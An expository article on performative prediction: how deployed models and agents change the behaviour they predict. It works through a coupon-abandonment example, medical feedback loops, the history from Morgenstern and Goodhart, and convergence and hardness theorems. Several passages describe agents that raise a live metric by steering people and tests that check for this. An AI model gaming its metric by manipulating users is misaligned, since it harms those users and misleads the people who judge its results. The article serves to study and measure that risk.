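# When an automated agent changes the behavior it measures and optimizes

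## How acting on data changes the data

An automated agent that observes people's behavior can change that behavior when it acts on what it observes and adjusts its actions to raise a score. Online shops, banks, hospitals, navigation services and video platforms all use such agents. (Here, "agent" always means the automated system, and "people" means those it observes.) Standard machine learning assumes that a model does not affect the data it predicts. This is a safe assumption for weather, since forecasting rain does not cause it, but it fails when a model's output reaches the people the model describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this concern to economists of the 1920s. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalized it mathematically for machine learning as performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the data later used to evaluate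 them.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers each put a $100 item in a shop's online cart, and the shop earns $30 on each sale. Six hundred buy, for a profit of $18,000, and 400 leave. An agent now emails a $10 coupon to everyone who leaves, and 100 of them come back and buy. Each of those sales earns $20, so total profit rises to $20,000. The agent tries to raise a live metric, meaning a number computed from current user behavior. Here the metric is the recovery rate, the share of leavers who return to buy, which is 25%.

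Shoppers then learn that abandoning a cart gets them a coupon by email. Of the 600 who used to pay full price, 300 now fill a cart, leave and wait for the email. That makes 700 leavers, of whom 400 return, so the recovery rate rises to 57%. But profit falls to $17,000, which is less than the shop earned before it offered coupons. The 300 remaining full-price sales bring in $9,000 of that, and the 400 discounted ones bring in $8,000.

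Each shopper who learns to wait for the coupon costs the shop $10 and adds one to both the number of shoppers who leave and the number recovered. With *k* such shoppers, profit is 20,000 − 10*k* dollars and the recovery rate is (100 + *k*)/(400 + *k*), so profit falls as the recovery rate rises. The coupon stops paying for itself at *k* = 200, when the recovery rate is 50%. The loss wouldn't show up in the number of sales either, because that stays at 700.

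The agent sees 400 shoppers leave without buying and sends them coupons. Shoppers learn that leaving gets them a coupon and start leaving for that reason, and the agent sets its next policy from data that include this new habit. In the records from before the coupons, no shopper who left came back to pay full price. A simple calculation therefore attributes all 400 recovered sales, or $8,000 of profit, to the coupon, even though 300 of those shoppers would have paid $100 without it. That result favors making the coupon larger or sending it sooner, and either change gives more people a reason to wait.

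Shoppers can also learn from the press how to get discounts. Gioino (2026), in *Those bots sending discounts to your email is dynamic pricing in action*, advised Fortune readers to abandon their carts and reported discount timings that Decodo, a company that sells web data, had gathered from 120 retailers during 2025. Fast-fashion shops typically sent a first discount within four to twelve hours and travel sites in as little as 15 minutes, while luxury retailers almost never sent one. Repeated searches for the same item could delay or suppress the offer, so Gioino also advised readers to browse in a private window and log in only when ready to buy. Decodo's figures cover only what retailers send. A randomized experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, is better evidence of how many shoppers wait for discounts.

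### Three ways an agent moves its own data

The waiting shoppers are making a strategic response, which means they change their behavior to get a better decision from the system. To do this, they need at least a rough idea of the rule. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of bank customers who change their payment patterns to suit a credit model, and a family that buys books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in the home. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) suggests that a hospital patient who knows that "high-risk" people get extra follow-up care might exaggerate symptoms at discharge.

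Steering means improving a score by changing what people do rather than by predicting or serving them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's result into how well it would do on people as they behave now, and what it gains or loses because its deployment changes their behavior. In the shop, the coupon recovers 25% of leavers as they originally behaved. It later recovers 57%, and the additional 32 points come entirely from shoppers who changed their behavior. Nobody has to plan this, because an agent that keeps whatever raises its metric will keep a policy that works by steering. People can also be steered without acting strategically. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. The shop involves both strategic behavior and steering, since shoppers waited to get a discount and their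 waiting raised the agent's score.

Selection can change the data even when nobody's behavior changes. A lender observes repayment only from the applicants it approved, so the data for its next model contain no outcomes for those it refused. If it refused some group by mistake, it gets no repayment data from that group to correct the mistake. Fybish and Susnjak describe loops in which such a group shrinks with each round of training and may vanish from the data. Similarly, the coupon agent emails every leaver, so it never observes what a leaver does without a coupon and cannot tell the 100 who needed the discount from the 300 who did not.

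Other changes would happen even with the agent switched off. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists ageing populations, new treatments and new ways of recording data among the reasons medical models become outdated. It treats separately the case where doctors act on a model's warnings and so prevent the events it predicted. A shop's data likewise changes with the holiday season and competitors' sales. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on fresh data, which works reasonably well for outside causes because they do not react to the new model. If the agent caused the change, deploying the retrained model can change the data again. The two kinds of cause are hard to separate in a shop's records, where a rise in abandoned carts in December looks much the same whether the season or the agent's coupon produced it.

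### Predictions that make themselves true or false

A self-fulfilling prediction leads people to act in a way that brings about the predicted outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Its model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold the treatment and the patient dies. After the same thing happens to similar patients, the retrained model lowers the estimate to 0%. Even if ECMO improves in the meantime, the estimate stays at 0%, because nobody in this group receives the treatment and the hospital has no data on how well it would now work for them.

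A self-defeating prediction leads people to prevent what it predicts. In the same authors' other example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will suffer a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, so a hospital that judged the model by accuracy might withdraw it even though it was saving lives.

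Accuracy after deployment is thus a poor guide to benefit. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one. In the paper's example, a cancer center wants to give less palliative radiotherapy. It stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors because a model correctly predicts that they will die sooner. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. The gap in survival between them and the other patients widens, and the model now separates long from short survivors better than before.

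If the center had previously treated no one and then begun treating the patients with the better outlook, the same gain in accuracy would have meant that patients benefited. The gain alone therefore doesn't show whether patients benefited. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after doctors start using it, the model was useless for their decisions, because the match can persist only if outcomes did not change.

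### Older statements of the problem

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would act on a forecast and make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for the effect of the forecast, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls that year. For example, a traffic service might announce what share of drivers will choose the main road. If 80% choose it when the service announces 0%, 20% choose it when the service announces 100%, and the response follows a straight line in between, then an announcement of 50% comes true. Some announcement will also come true if the response follows a curve, as long as the curve is unbroken. On a square graph with the announcement on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical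 axis, any such curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where announcement and outcome are equal.

This proves only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster must know the whole response, including how far people will believe the announcement, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Whether a correct forecast exists also depends on the setting. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

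Charles Goodhart's version came out of British monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of work from the 1970s, examined the system that the authorities had adopted in 1971 and called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". His law is that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as worded in *Money, Inflation and the Constitutional Position of the Central Bank* (Friedman and Goodhart, 2003). Before the coupons, leaving a full cart was a reliable sign that a shopper would not pay $100. Once a discount depended on it, 300 of the 700 shoppers who left full carts would have paid that price. Writers have since applied the law so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Its popular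 form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, covers only part of performative prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that drivers who crowd onto a recommended route make the prediction wrong without manipulating any measure.

Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticized economists' use of forecasting models to compare policies. People's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so, Lucas wrote, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". A model can therefore forecast the next quarter well and still give no useful information about an untried policy. The error can be large. By his rough calculation, an investment tax credit that typically lasts one year, and that firms know to be temporary, could have about 4.5 times the effect of one they expect to be permanent. Lucas thought economists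 could still forecast the response to a stable rule that people understood, but that policy makers who wanted such forecasts would have to share their plans with citizens.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorems establish what follows from stated assumptions. The result about harmful medical models proves that a model can hurt patients and still look accurate, but it does not show how many hospitals use such a model. Much of the theory also assumes that a policy always meets the same response, however long it has been running, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call statelessness. This assumption fails in the coupon example because shoppers remember the first period. The same policy recovers 25% of leavers in that period and 57% in the second.

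Field experiments assign policies to real people at random. Outside causes then affect both groups alike, so a difference between the groups is evidence of the policy's effect. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomizing whole hospital units, but they concede that such trials are expensive, sometimes unethical, and so slow that patients and practice may change before the results arrive. Short trials, however, can miss later losses. A trial that ended in the coupon's first period would have shown a gain of $2,000. People in the comparison group may also hear about the coupon and start waiting for it, which hides part of the damage.

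In a laboratory, researchers can explain the rule to some participants, conceal it from others and see who changes their behavior. These experiments give good evidence of why people respond, but weaker evidence of how much they would respond with their own money at stake and months to practice. Observational studies can cover years and whole populations, but they have to separate the agent's influence from everything else that changed in the same period. They do this best when a rule took effect on a known date or applies only beyond a cutoff.

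Tests of AI agents examine the agent's part in the feedback loop. The tester gives an agent a live metric and some means of influencing people, then records whether the agent steers them. Researchers can repeat such a test many times and vary what the agent knows, which a shop cannot do with its customers. When the users are simulated, though, the results provide evidence about the agent but little about how real shoppers, patients or borrowers would react to it.

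## When repeated retraining settles down

When a model changes its own data, its operator will usually retrain it on the new data, which can change the data again. In *Performative Prediction*, which gave the field its name, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved that this cycle settles down under certain conditions, roughly when a small change in the model causes only a small change in what people do. Most later theory starts from the paper's definitions.

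### Definitions

A model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. In a credit model, they might be the weights on income, debt and age. Let *z* be one person's record, usually some features *x* and an outcome *y*. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts that record. The distribution map *D* gives, for each θ, the population of records *D*(θ) that people produce once that model is in use.

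Risk(θ, *D*(θ′)) is the average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over the records *z* in *D*(θ′), which is the loss of model θ on the data that model θ′ produced.

| Term | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Performative risk | PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) | A model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces |
| Performatively optimal model, θₒ | PR(θₒ) ≤ PR(θ) for every θ | No other model has a lower loss, when each is judged on the data it would itself produce |
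| Performatively stable model, θₛ | Risk(θₛ, *D*(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, *D*(θₛ)) for every θ | No other model has a lower loss on the data that θₛ produces |
| Repeated retraining | θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, *D*(θₜ)) | Fit the next model to the data that the current one produced, deploy it, and do so again |

A model is stable if retraining on the data collected after its deployment returns the same model. An operator can check this with a single deployment, by collecting the data, refitting and comparing the two models. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that nobody can check optimality this way, because it depends on how other models would perform on the data they would produce, which the operator has never seen. In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

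The theory assumes that a given model always produces the same response, so *D*(θ) for the coupon shop would have to describe shoppers who have already learned about the coupon. The theory does not cover the weeks when they are still learning.

### A loan model that confirms itself

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The arithmetic is easier to follow with a loan as the example. A bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. Borrowers fall into two groups, *x* = +1 and *x* = −1. The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θ*x*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where ε is the strength of the model's influence. Without the model, the two groups would default at rates of ½ + μ and ½ − μ.

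Let both μ and ε be 0.2. With no model in use, θ is 0, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second default. The loss is the squared error, so the best model on any data predicts each group's actual default rate. Retraining therefore replaces θ with

θ′ = μ + εθ.

The first trained model has θ = 0.2 and predicts that 70% of the riskier group will default. The bank raises that group's interest rate, 74% of the group defaults, and retraining gives θ = 0.24. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496. The sequence approaches the value at which θ = μ + εθ, namely μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the model correctly predicts that 75% of the riskier group will default.

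The settled model is accurate, but five of those 75 percentage points come from the bank's own interest rates. The bank's data would not show this because every record now comes from borrowers who paid those rates. The settled value also differs from the performatively optimal one.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem compares how strongly people respond with how firmly the data determine the best model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the response by the sensitivity ε. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

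*W*(*D*(θ), *D*(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side contains the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. On the left, *W* is the earth mover's distance between the two populations of records. If each population is a heap of earth, *W* is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. If a new model leads 10% of borrowers to raise one feature by 2 units and the rest change nothing, the distance is 0.2, the same as if every borrower had raised it by 0.2. In the loan example, raising θ by 0.1 changes the outcome for 2% of borrowers, so the distance is 0.02 and the sensitivity is 0.2. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) summarizes the condition as "Similar models lead to similar distributions".

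The other two conditions concern the loss. The gradient of the loss is its slope as the parameters change, and the minimum lies where the average slope is zero. The loss is β-smooth if the gradient changes by at most β times any change in the parameters, and by at most β times any change in the record. The loss is γ-strongly convex if

ℓ(*z*; θ) ≥ ℓ(*z*; θ′) + ∇ℓ(*z*; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

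for all θ and θ′, where ∇ℓ is the gradient. The first two terms on the right describe a straight line (or a flat surface) that touches the loss at θ′. The last term requires the loss to curve upward away from it at a minimum rate. Such a loss has the shape of a bowl with one lowest point. Ordinary convexity is the case γ = 0, which permits flat stretches and straight slopes.

Let *G*(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data of θ. The theorem states that if the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex and the map is ε-sensitive, then for any two models

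‖*G*(θ) − *G*(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If, in addition, ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After *t* rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the starting distance. Each round therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, which is called linear convergence.

In the loan example β and γ are both 2, so the limit on ε is 1 and each round should cut the gap to at most a fifth of its previous size. The distances from 0.25 match this, at 0.05, 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0004. Convergence can be much slower near the limit. Shrinking the gap a hundredfold takes three rounds with a factor of 0.2 and 44 rounds with a factor of 0.9. If the bank retrains once a quarter, that means nine months in the first case and eleven years in the second.

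### Why retraining brings models closer together

Suppose two different models, θ and θ′, are each retrained on their own data. By sensitivity, their two populations of records are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart in earth mover's distance. Smoothness limits how much the slope of any fixed model's loss can change from one record to another. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem uses this limit to bound the difference between the average slopes on the two populations. That difference is at most β times the distance between the populations, and therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.

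We can apply this to the model *G*(θ′), which is the best fit to the data of θ′. Its slope on that data is zero, leaving aside cases where the best fit lies on the edge of the permitted range, so its slope on the data of θ is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. By strong convexity, the slope on the data of θ grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit to that data, *G*(θ), so the slope at *G*(θ′) is at least γ‖*G*(θ) − *G*(θ′)‖. Combining the two bounds and dividing by γ gives the inequality in the theorem.

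When εβ/γ is below 1, retraining moves any two models closer together by at least a fixed proportion. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that does this on a suitable space has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point.

The 2020 theorem goes beyond the 1954 argument of Simon and of Grunberg and Modigliani, which Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic present as a forerunner of stability. That argument gave the forecaster no way to find the right forecast without knowing people's whole response to it, whereas under the theorem the operator only has to keep refitting and needs no model of how people respond.

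It is harder to know in advance that the theorem applies. Sensitivity is a bound over all pairs of models, but an operator sees data only from the models it has deployed. Successive changes in the parameters give a partial test, because under the theorem each change can be at most εβ/γ times the previous one. In the loan example the changes are 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and 0.0016. If the changes stopped shrinking, and neither sampling noise nor outside causes could explain it, the condition must have failed. Steadily shrinking changes show only that the response has been mild for the models deployed so far.

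### What goes wrong without each assumption

For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues also built a case in which the others hold but retraining never settles, so none of the assumptions can be dropped without a replacement.

The paper shows that ordinary convexity does not guarantee that retraining settles. Its example uses the linear loss ℓ = β*y*θ, with θ between −1 and 1 and every outcome *y* equal to εθ. Suppose the first model has θ = 0.01. The outcome is then slightly positive, so the loss is a line that slopes upward, and retraining picks its lowest point, θ = −1. That makes the outcome negative, so the line slopes downward and retraining picks θ = 1. The model then flips between 1 and −1 forever. This happens for any positive ε, however small, because a straight line has no curvature to keep its lowest point near the middle. A stable model does exist at θ = 0, but retraining reaches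 it only by starting there. The paper proves that a stable model exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters have a bounded range, so its existence is weak evidence that retraining will reach it.

Smoothness rules out kinks like the one in the paper's counterexample, which combines a bowl with a steep ramp that abruptly becomes flat. The position of the bend depends on the outcome, which is again εθ. When ε is 0.1 and the ramp is steep enough, the best model is always the one at the bend, and retraining alternates between θ = 2 and θ = −5.

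The limit on ε matters even for the well-behaved squared error (*y* − θ)². If every outcome is 1 + εθ, retraining gives θ′ = 1 + εθ. Because β equals γ, the limit is 1. Starting from θ = 0, retraining with ε = 0.5 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. With ε = 1, each round adds 1, and no stable model exists. With ε = 2, the sequence is 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, even though θ = −1 would be stable. Retraining can still converge for some other responses stronger than the limit.

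Some maps have no finite sensitivity. Suppose θ must lie between 0 and 1, the loss is again (*y* − θ)², and every outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when it is below ½. Models at 0.499 and 0.5 are almost identical, yet they produce entirely different data. A model at 0 produces outcomes of 1, so retraining moves it to 1. It then produces outcomes of 0, so the next retraining moves it back to 0. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and no stable model exists. A navigation service would face a similar problem if all its drivers avoided a road as soon as its predicted traffic passed a certain level.

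A cutoff doesn't have to cause this. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic consider a government that subsidizes everyone below a certain poverty score. Moving the cutoff a little changes the treatment only of people whose scores are close to it, so the sensitivity depends on how many people that is and how strongly the subsidy affects them. The alternating example behaves differently because one tiny change in the model switches the whole population at once.

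### Weaker assumptions and smaller steps

Real data often contain people who never respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that if they make up a share α of the data, the shrinkage factor falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If half of a lender's applicants don't respond to how it scores them, retraining can still converge with twice as much sensitivity among the others. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* finds that retraining converges on a wider range of problems when it uses records from earlier rounds as well as the latest.

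Strong convexity is a severe restriction because the neural networks that most modern systems rely on do not satisfy it. Swapping two of a network's internal units changes its parameters but not its predictions, so the loss usually has many lowest points. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions, which are what people encounter. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as the squared error is. If the data respond weakly enough to the predictions, retraining converges to one set of stable predictions, or close to it when the possible prediction functions do not form a convex set.

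In exchange, they measure changes in the data by the χ² divergence, a stricter measure that becomes infinite if the new data include kinds of record that the old data lacked. This suits their example of a social media user who edits and resubmits a rejected post, which they model as a fresh draw from the existing range of posts. The measure is unsuitable when people change in ways that produce new kinds of record.

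An operator can also make the loss more strongly convex by adding a penalty on large parameters, as Perdomo and colleagues suggest. However, the penalty can make predictions less accurate. In the loan example, adding θ² to the loss halves every retrained value, so that θ′ = 0.1 + 0.1θ. The gap now shrinks tenfold each round, but the model settles at θ = 0.11, where it predicts that 61% of the riskier group will default, when 72% do.

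Many automated agents adjust their parameters slightly after each batch of data instead of refitting them from scratch. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges too, but under a tighter limit on ε. With very small steps, that limit approaches γ/(β + γ), or ½ in the loan example instead of 1. They left open whether the gap is real or an artifact of the proof. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic compared deploying the model after every small update with deploying it periodically, for estimating an average that shifts with the estimate. Deploying after every update did better when the influence was weak, while periodic deployment did better when the influence was strong and the starting point was poor. In one comparison, periodic deployment took 200 deployments against 50,000.

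The results so far assume that the operator sees the whole population. With a limited sample, the model can be expected only to get close to the stable point and stay there. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so when ε is below γ/(2β), half the original limit, and each round supplies enough records. The number of records their proof requires grows very fast with the number of values in each record. With ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted distance from the stable point multiplies the required number by 2¹¹, or 2,048, though far fewer records may be enough in practice.

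### Strategic classification

So far ε has been an assumed number. Strategic classification, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, derives it from people's incentives. In the model, as described in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a decision maker announces a rule, and people who know the rule choose which features to present. Each person maximizes the value of the resulting decision minus the cost of changing their features. In the basic version, these changes are pure gaming. For example, opening another credit card may improve an applicant's score without making them more likely to repay.

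Perdomo and colleagues use a linear benefit and a quadratic cost. A loan applicant has features *x* and faces a model that predicts a higher risk of default when θ·*x* is higher. The applicant picks new features *x*′ to maximize

−θ·*x*′ − ‖*x*′ − *x*‖²/(2ε).

Consider a single feature with a positive weight θ. Lowering it by an amount *s* improves the applicant's score by θ*s* and costs *s*²/(2ε). The first bit of change is almost free, but each further bit costs more. The applicant stops when the cost of the next bit, *s*/ε, equals its benefit, θ. This gives *s* = εθ. The same reasoning applies to every feature, so people move from *x* to

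*x*′ = *x* − εθ.

If the weight is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, every applicant lowers the feature by 0.1, which improves the score by 0.05 at a cost of 0.025. If the bank raises the weight to 0.6, everyone lowers the feature by 0.12. The weight has changed by 0.1 and the data by 0.02, a ratio of 0.2, so the ε in the cost formula is also the sensitivity in the convergence theorem. Because ε is larger when features are easier to change, repeated retraining settles down in this model as long as gaming is hard enough.

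In this response, everybody moves by the same amount in the same direction, so every applicant's score falls by the same ε‖θ‖² and their ranking doesn't change. A bank that knew ε could undo the effect by shifting its cutoff. Podimata describes a version of the model with a less uniform response, in which people care only about whether they are accepted. If acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility and each unit of change subtracts δ, people who fall short by less than 1/δ move up to the cutoff and all others stay where they are. The shoppers in the coupon example face this kind of choice, since they either get the $10 or do not, and those who find waiting too troublesome pay full price.

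### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit dataset from Kaggle, the data-competition website. They used 18,357 records with ten features each, and 45% of the records came from people who had defaulted. Their simulated applicants could alter only three features: the share of available credit they were using, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The bank's model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. A penalty on large weights made the loss strongly convex. In each round the applicants moved to *x* − εθ and the bank refitted the model to the altered records.

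The researchers ran this with ε set to 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to converge when ε was too large. In a reduced version with only two features, both open to gaming, a large ε made the model swing back and forth. Updating in small steps gave a similar pattern but took much longer.

Only the run with ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition. The penalty set γ at 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027. The researchers had scaled the features to a standard deviation of 1, so at ε = 0.01 a weight of 0.3 leads applicants to change a feature by 0.003 standard deviations, which is hardly any gaming. At ε = 1,000 the same weight would require a change of 300 standard deviations, which no applicant could make. The realistic cases lie in between, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

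The financial records are real, but the applicants' response to the bank's model is simulated. The documentation of WhyNot, a software package that includes the simulator, lists Kaggle as the source of the data and the 2020 paper as the source of the dynamics. The simulation therefore shows how retraining behaves if applicants follow the formula, but not whether they do. The formula assumes that all applicants know the bank's exact weights, respond perfectly to them, and have the same costs. Podimata calls the assumption of full knowledge "far from the truth", because people do adapt to decision rules but seldom know them in full.

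## What happens when people respond strongly

The 2020 theorem guarantees that repeated retraining settles down, but the guarantee holds only if people respond weakly and smoothly to changes in the model. Many institutions make decisions by comparing predictions with a cutoff, which can make people's response strong, abrupt or both.

Wisconsin's education department, for example, ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It scored students in grades 6 to 9 using more than 40 features, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Twice a year, schools received a list that labeled each student green, yellow or red (Route Fifty, *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm*, 2023). Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, report that a student's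 actual chance of graduating jumps where the predicted chance falls below the cutoff for extra help.

The cause of such a jump would be hard to identify, because the department gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did. Farina and Perdomo base the claim on *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025), which itself questions how much individual predictions add where inequality drives outcomes.

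The sensitivity can be finite even when outcomes jump at a cutoff, as in the poverty-subsidy example. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, calculate it for a bank that lends to everyone above a cutoff, where a loan changes a borrower's chance of default by λ. If the density of applicants along the score is at most *B*, the sensitivity is at most λ*B*. With λ = 0.2 and scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, this upper bound is 0.2. If scores crowd around the cutoff at ten times that density, the bound is 2, and if many applicants share exactly the same score, there may be no finite bound.

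### Why a stable model can be hard to find

The 2020 theorem requires εβ/γ, written here as ρ, to be below 1. When ρ is above 1, retraining may not find a stable model even if one exists. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better method could find one. They proved that finding a stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is barely above 1, the loss is the squared error and people's response is linear.

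PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Typically, the proof that a solution exists describes a path that must end at one, but the path can be exponentially long. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player of a game gains by switching alone. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. A fast general method for finding stable models would therefore give one for finding Nash equilibria, which most researchers think is impossible.

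The proof turns a hard problem into a retraining problem. With the squared error, the best model is the average record, so retraining replaces θ with *g*(θ), the average that people produce in response to θ. A stable model is a fixed point of *g*, a value that *g* leaves unchanged. If people respond so that retraining moves the model 1% of the way from θ to *T*(θ), where *T* is any map whose fixed points are hard to find, then *g* has the same fixed points as *T*. But the sensitivity of *g* is close to 1, because retraining leaves the model mostly unchanged. If *T* stretches distances at most fivefold, the sensitivity of *g* is at most 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04.

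Smaller steps bring ρ closer to 1, but they also make every model look nearly stable, so the problem stays hard only when the answer must be more precise. A model is stable to within 0.001 if no permitted change to it would, to a first approximation, reduce the loss by more than 0.001. With the paper's constants, finding such a model is hard at a ρ of about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that learns about people only by deploying models and refitting them needs, in the worst case, a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

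Some cases can still be easy. If the response is linear and the parameters are unbounded, finding a stable model means solving a set of linear equations. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that methods other than plain retraining work when ρ is 1 or very slightly more. Their proof that stable models are hard to find in strategic classification covers only a version where the decision maker also controls the cost of gaming, for example through audits. The ordinary version remains open, and they suspect it may be easier.

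Strong responses also make data less informative. Mahrous and Di Pietro study prediction sets, which list several possible outcomes and are meant to include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They measure sensitivity, *L*, by the share of records that change. To achieve the chosen probability at the stable model, an operator needs about 1/(1 − *L*)² times as much data as without feedback, which is 4 times as much at *L* = 0.5 and 100 times at *L* = 0.9. When *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee that probability in every case unless it lists every possible outcome.

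Their proof compares two populations. People in one default slightly more often than the model predicts, and people in the other slightly less often. Retraining gradually pushes the first population toward a default rate near 100% and the second toward one near 0%. Under any given model, though, the two populations produce almost the same data. For any number of records the operator collects, the difference can be small enough to go undetected.

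### Stable mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness result by letting the operator choose at random among several models. In the earlier example where outcomes switch from 1 to 0 once θ reaches ½, no stable model exists, and plain retraining has a loss of 1 in every round. If the operator instead refits the model to all the records collected so far, each new model is the average of past outcomes. Starting from 0, the next models are 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and 3/7, and the sequence converges to ½.

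These two ways of retraining differ in their regret, which is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model on the same records:

Regret(*T*) = Σ ℓ(*z*ₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(*z*ₜ; θ),

where both sums run over rounds 1 to *T*. A learning algorithm has vanishing regret if Regret(*T*)/*T* falls toward zero for every possible sequence of records. In the example, a model fixed at ½ would lose ¼ in each round. The regret of plain retraining therefore grows by ¾ a round, whereas refitting to all past records has vanishing regret.

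The theorem applies to any deterministic algorithm with vanishing regret, provided that the loss is bounded. In each round the algorithm deploys a model θₜ and sees one record drawn from *D*(θₜ). After *T* rounds, the operator draws at random from the *T* models deployed so far, each with equal probability. For every alternative model θ′, on average over the random records,

mean of Risk(θₜ, *D*(θₜ)) ≤ mean of Risk(θ′, *D*(θₜ)) + Regret(*T*)/*T*.

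On the data the mixture produces, no single model does better than the mixture by more than Regret(*T*)/*T*. This holds however sensitive the distribution map is, even if the map is discontinuous.

The argument compares θₜ with θ′ in one round. The algorithm chooses θₜ before it receives the record *z*ₜ, which is a random draw from *D*(θₜ). The difference between the two models' losses on that record is therefore an unbiased estimate of their difference on the whole population. Over many rounds, the estimation errors average out to zero. The observed differences add up to at most the regret, because regret compares the deployed models with the best alternative on those same records. The argument holds however people respond, because the bound on regret holds for any records, including ones that depend on the model just deployed.

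*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) had already shown that one can always find a randomized stable predictor when predictions change outcomes but not features. The new theorem also covers cases where people change their features, as in strategic classification.

How quickly the gap shrinks depends on the loss. In the table, *G* is the steepest slope of the loss, *R* is the width of the permitted range of parameters and *d* is the number of parameters.

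| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the gap after *T* rounds |
|---|---|---|
| γ-strongly convex | Refitting to all past records, or small steps | (*G*²/2γ)(1 + log *T*)/*T* |
| Convex | Small steps that shrink over time | 1.5*GR*/√*T* |
| Squared or logistic, without a penalty | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | Proportional to *d* log *T*/*T* |

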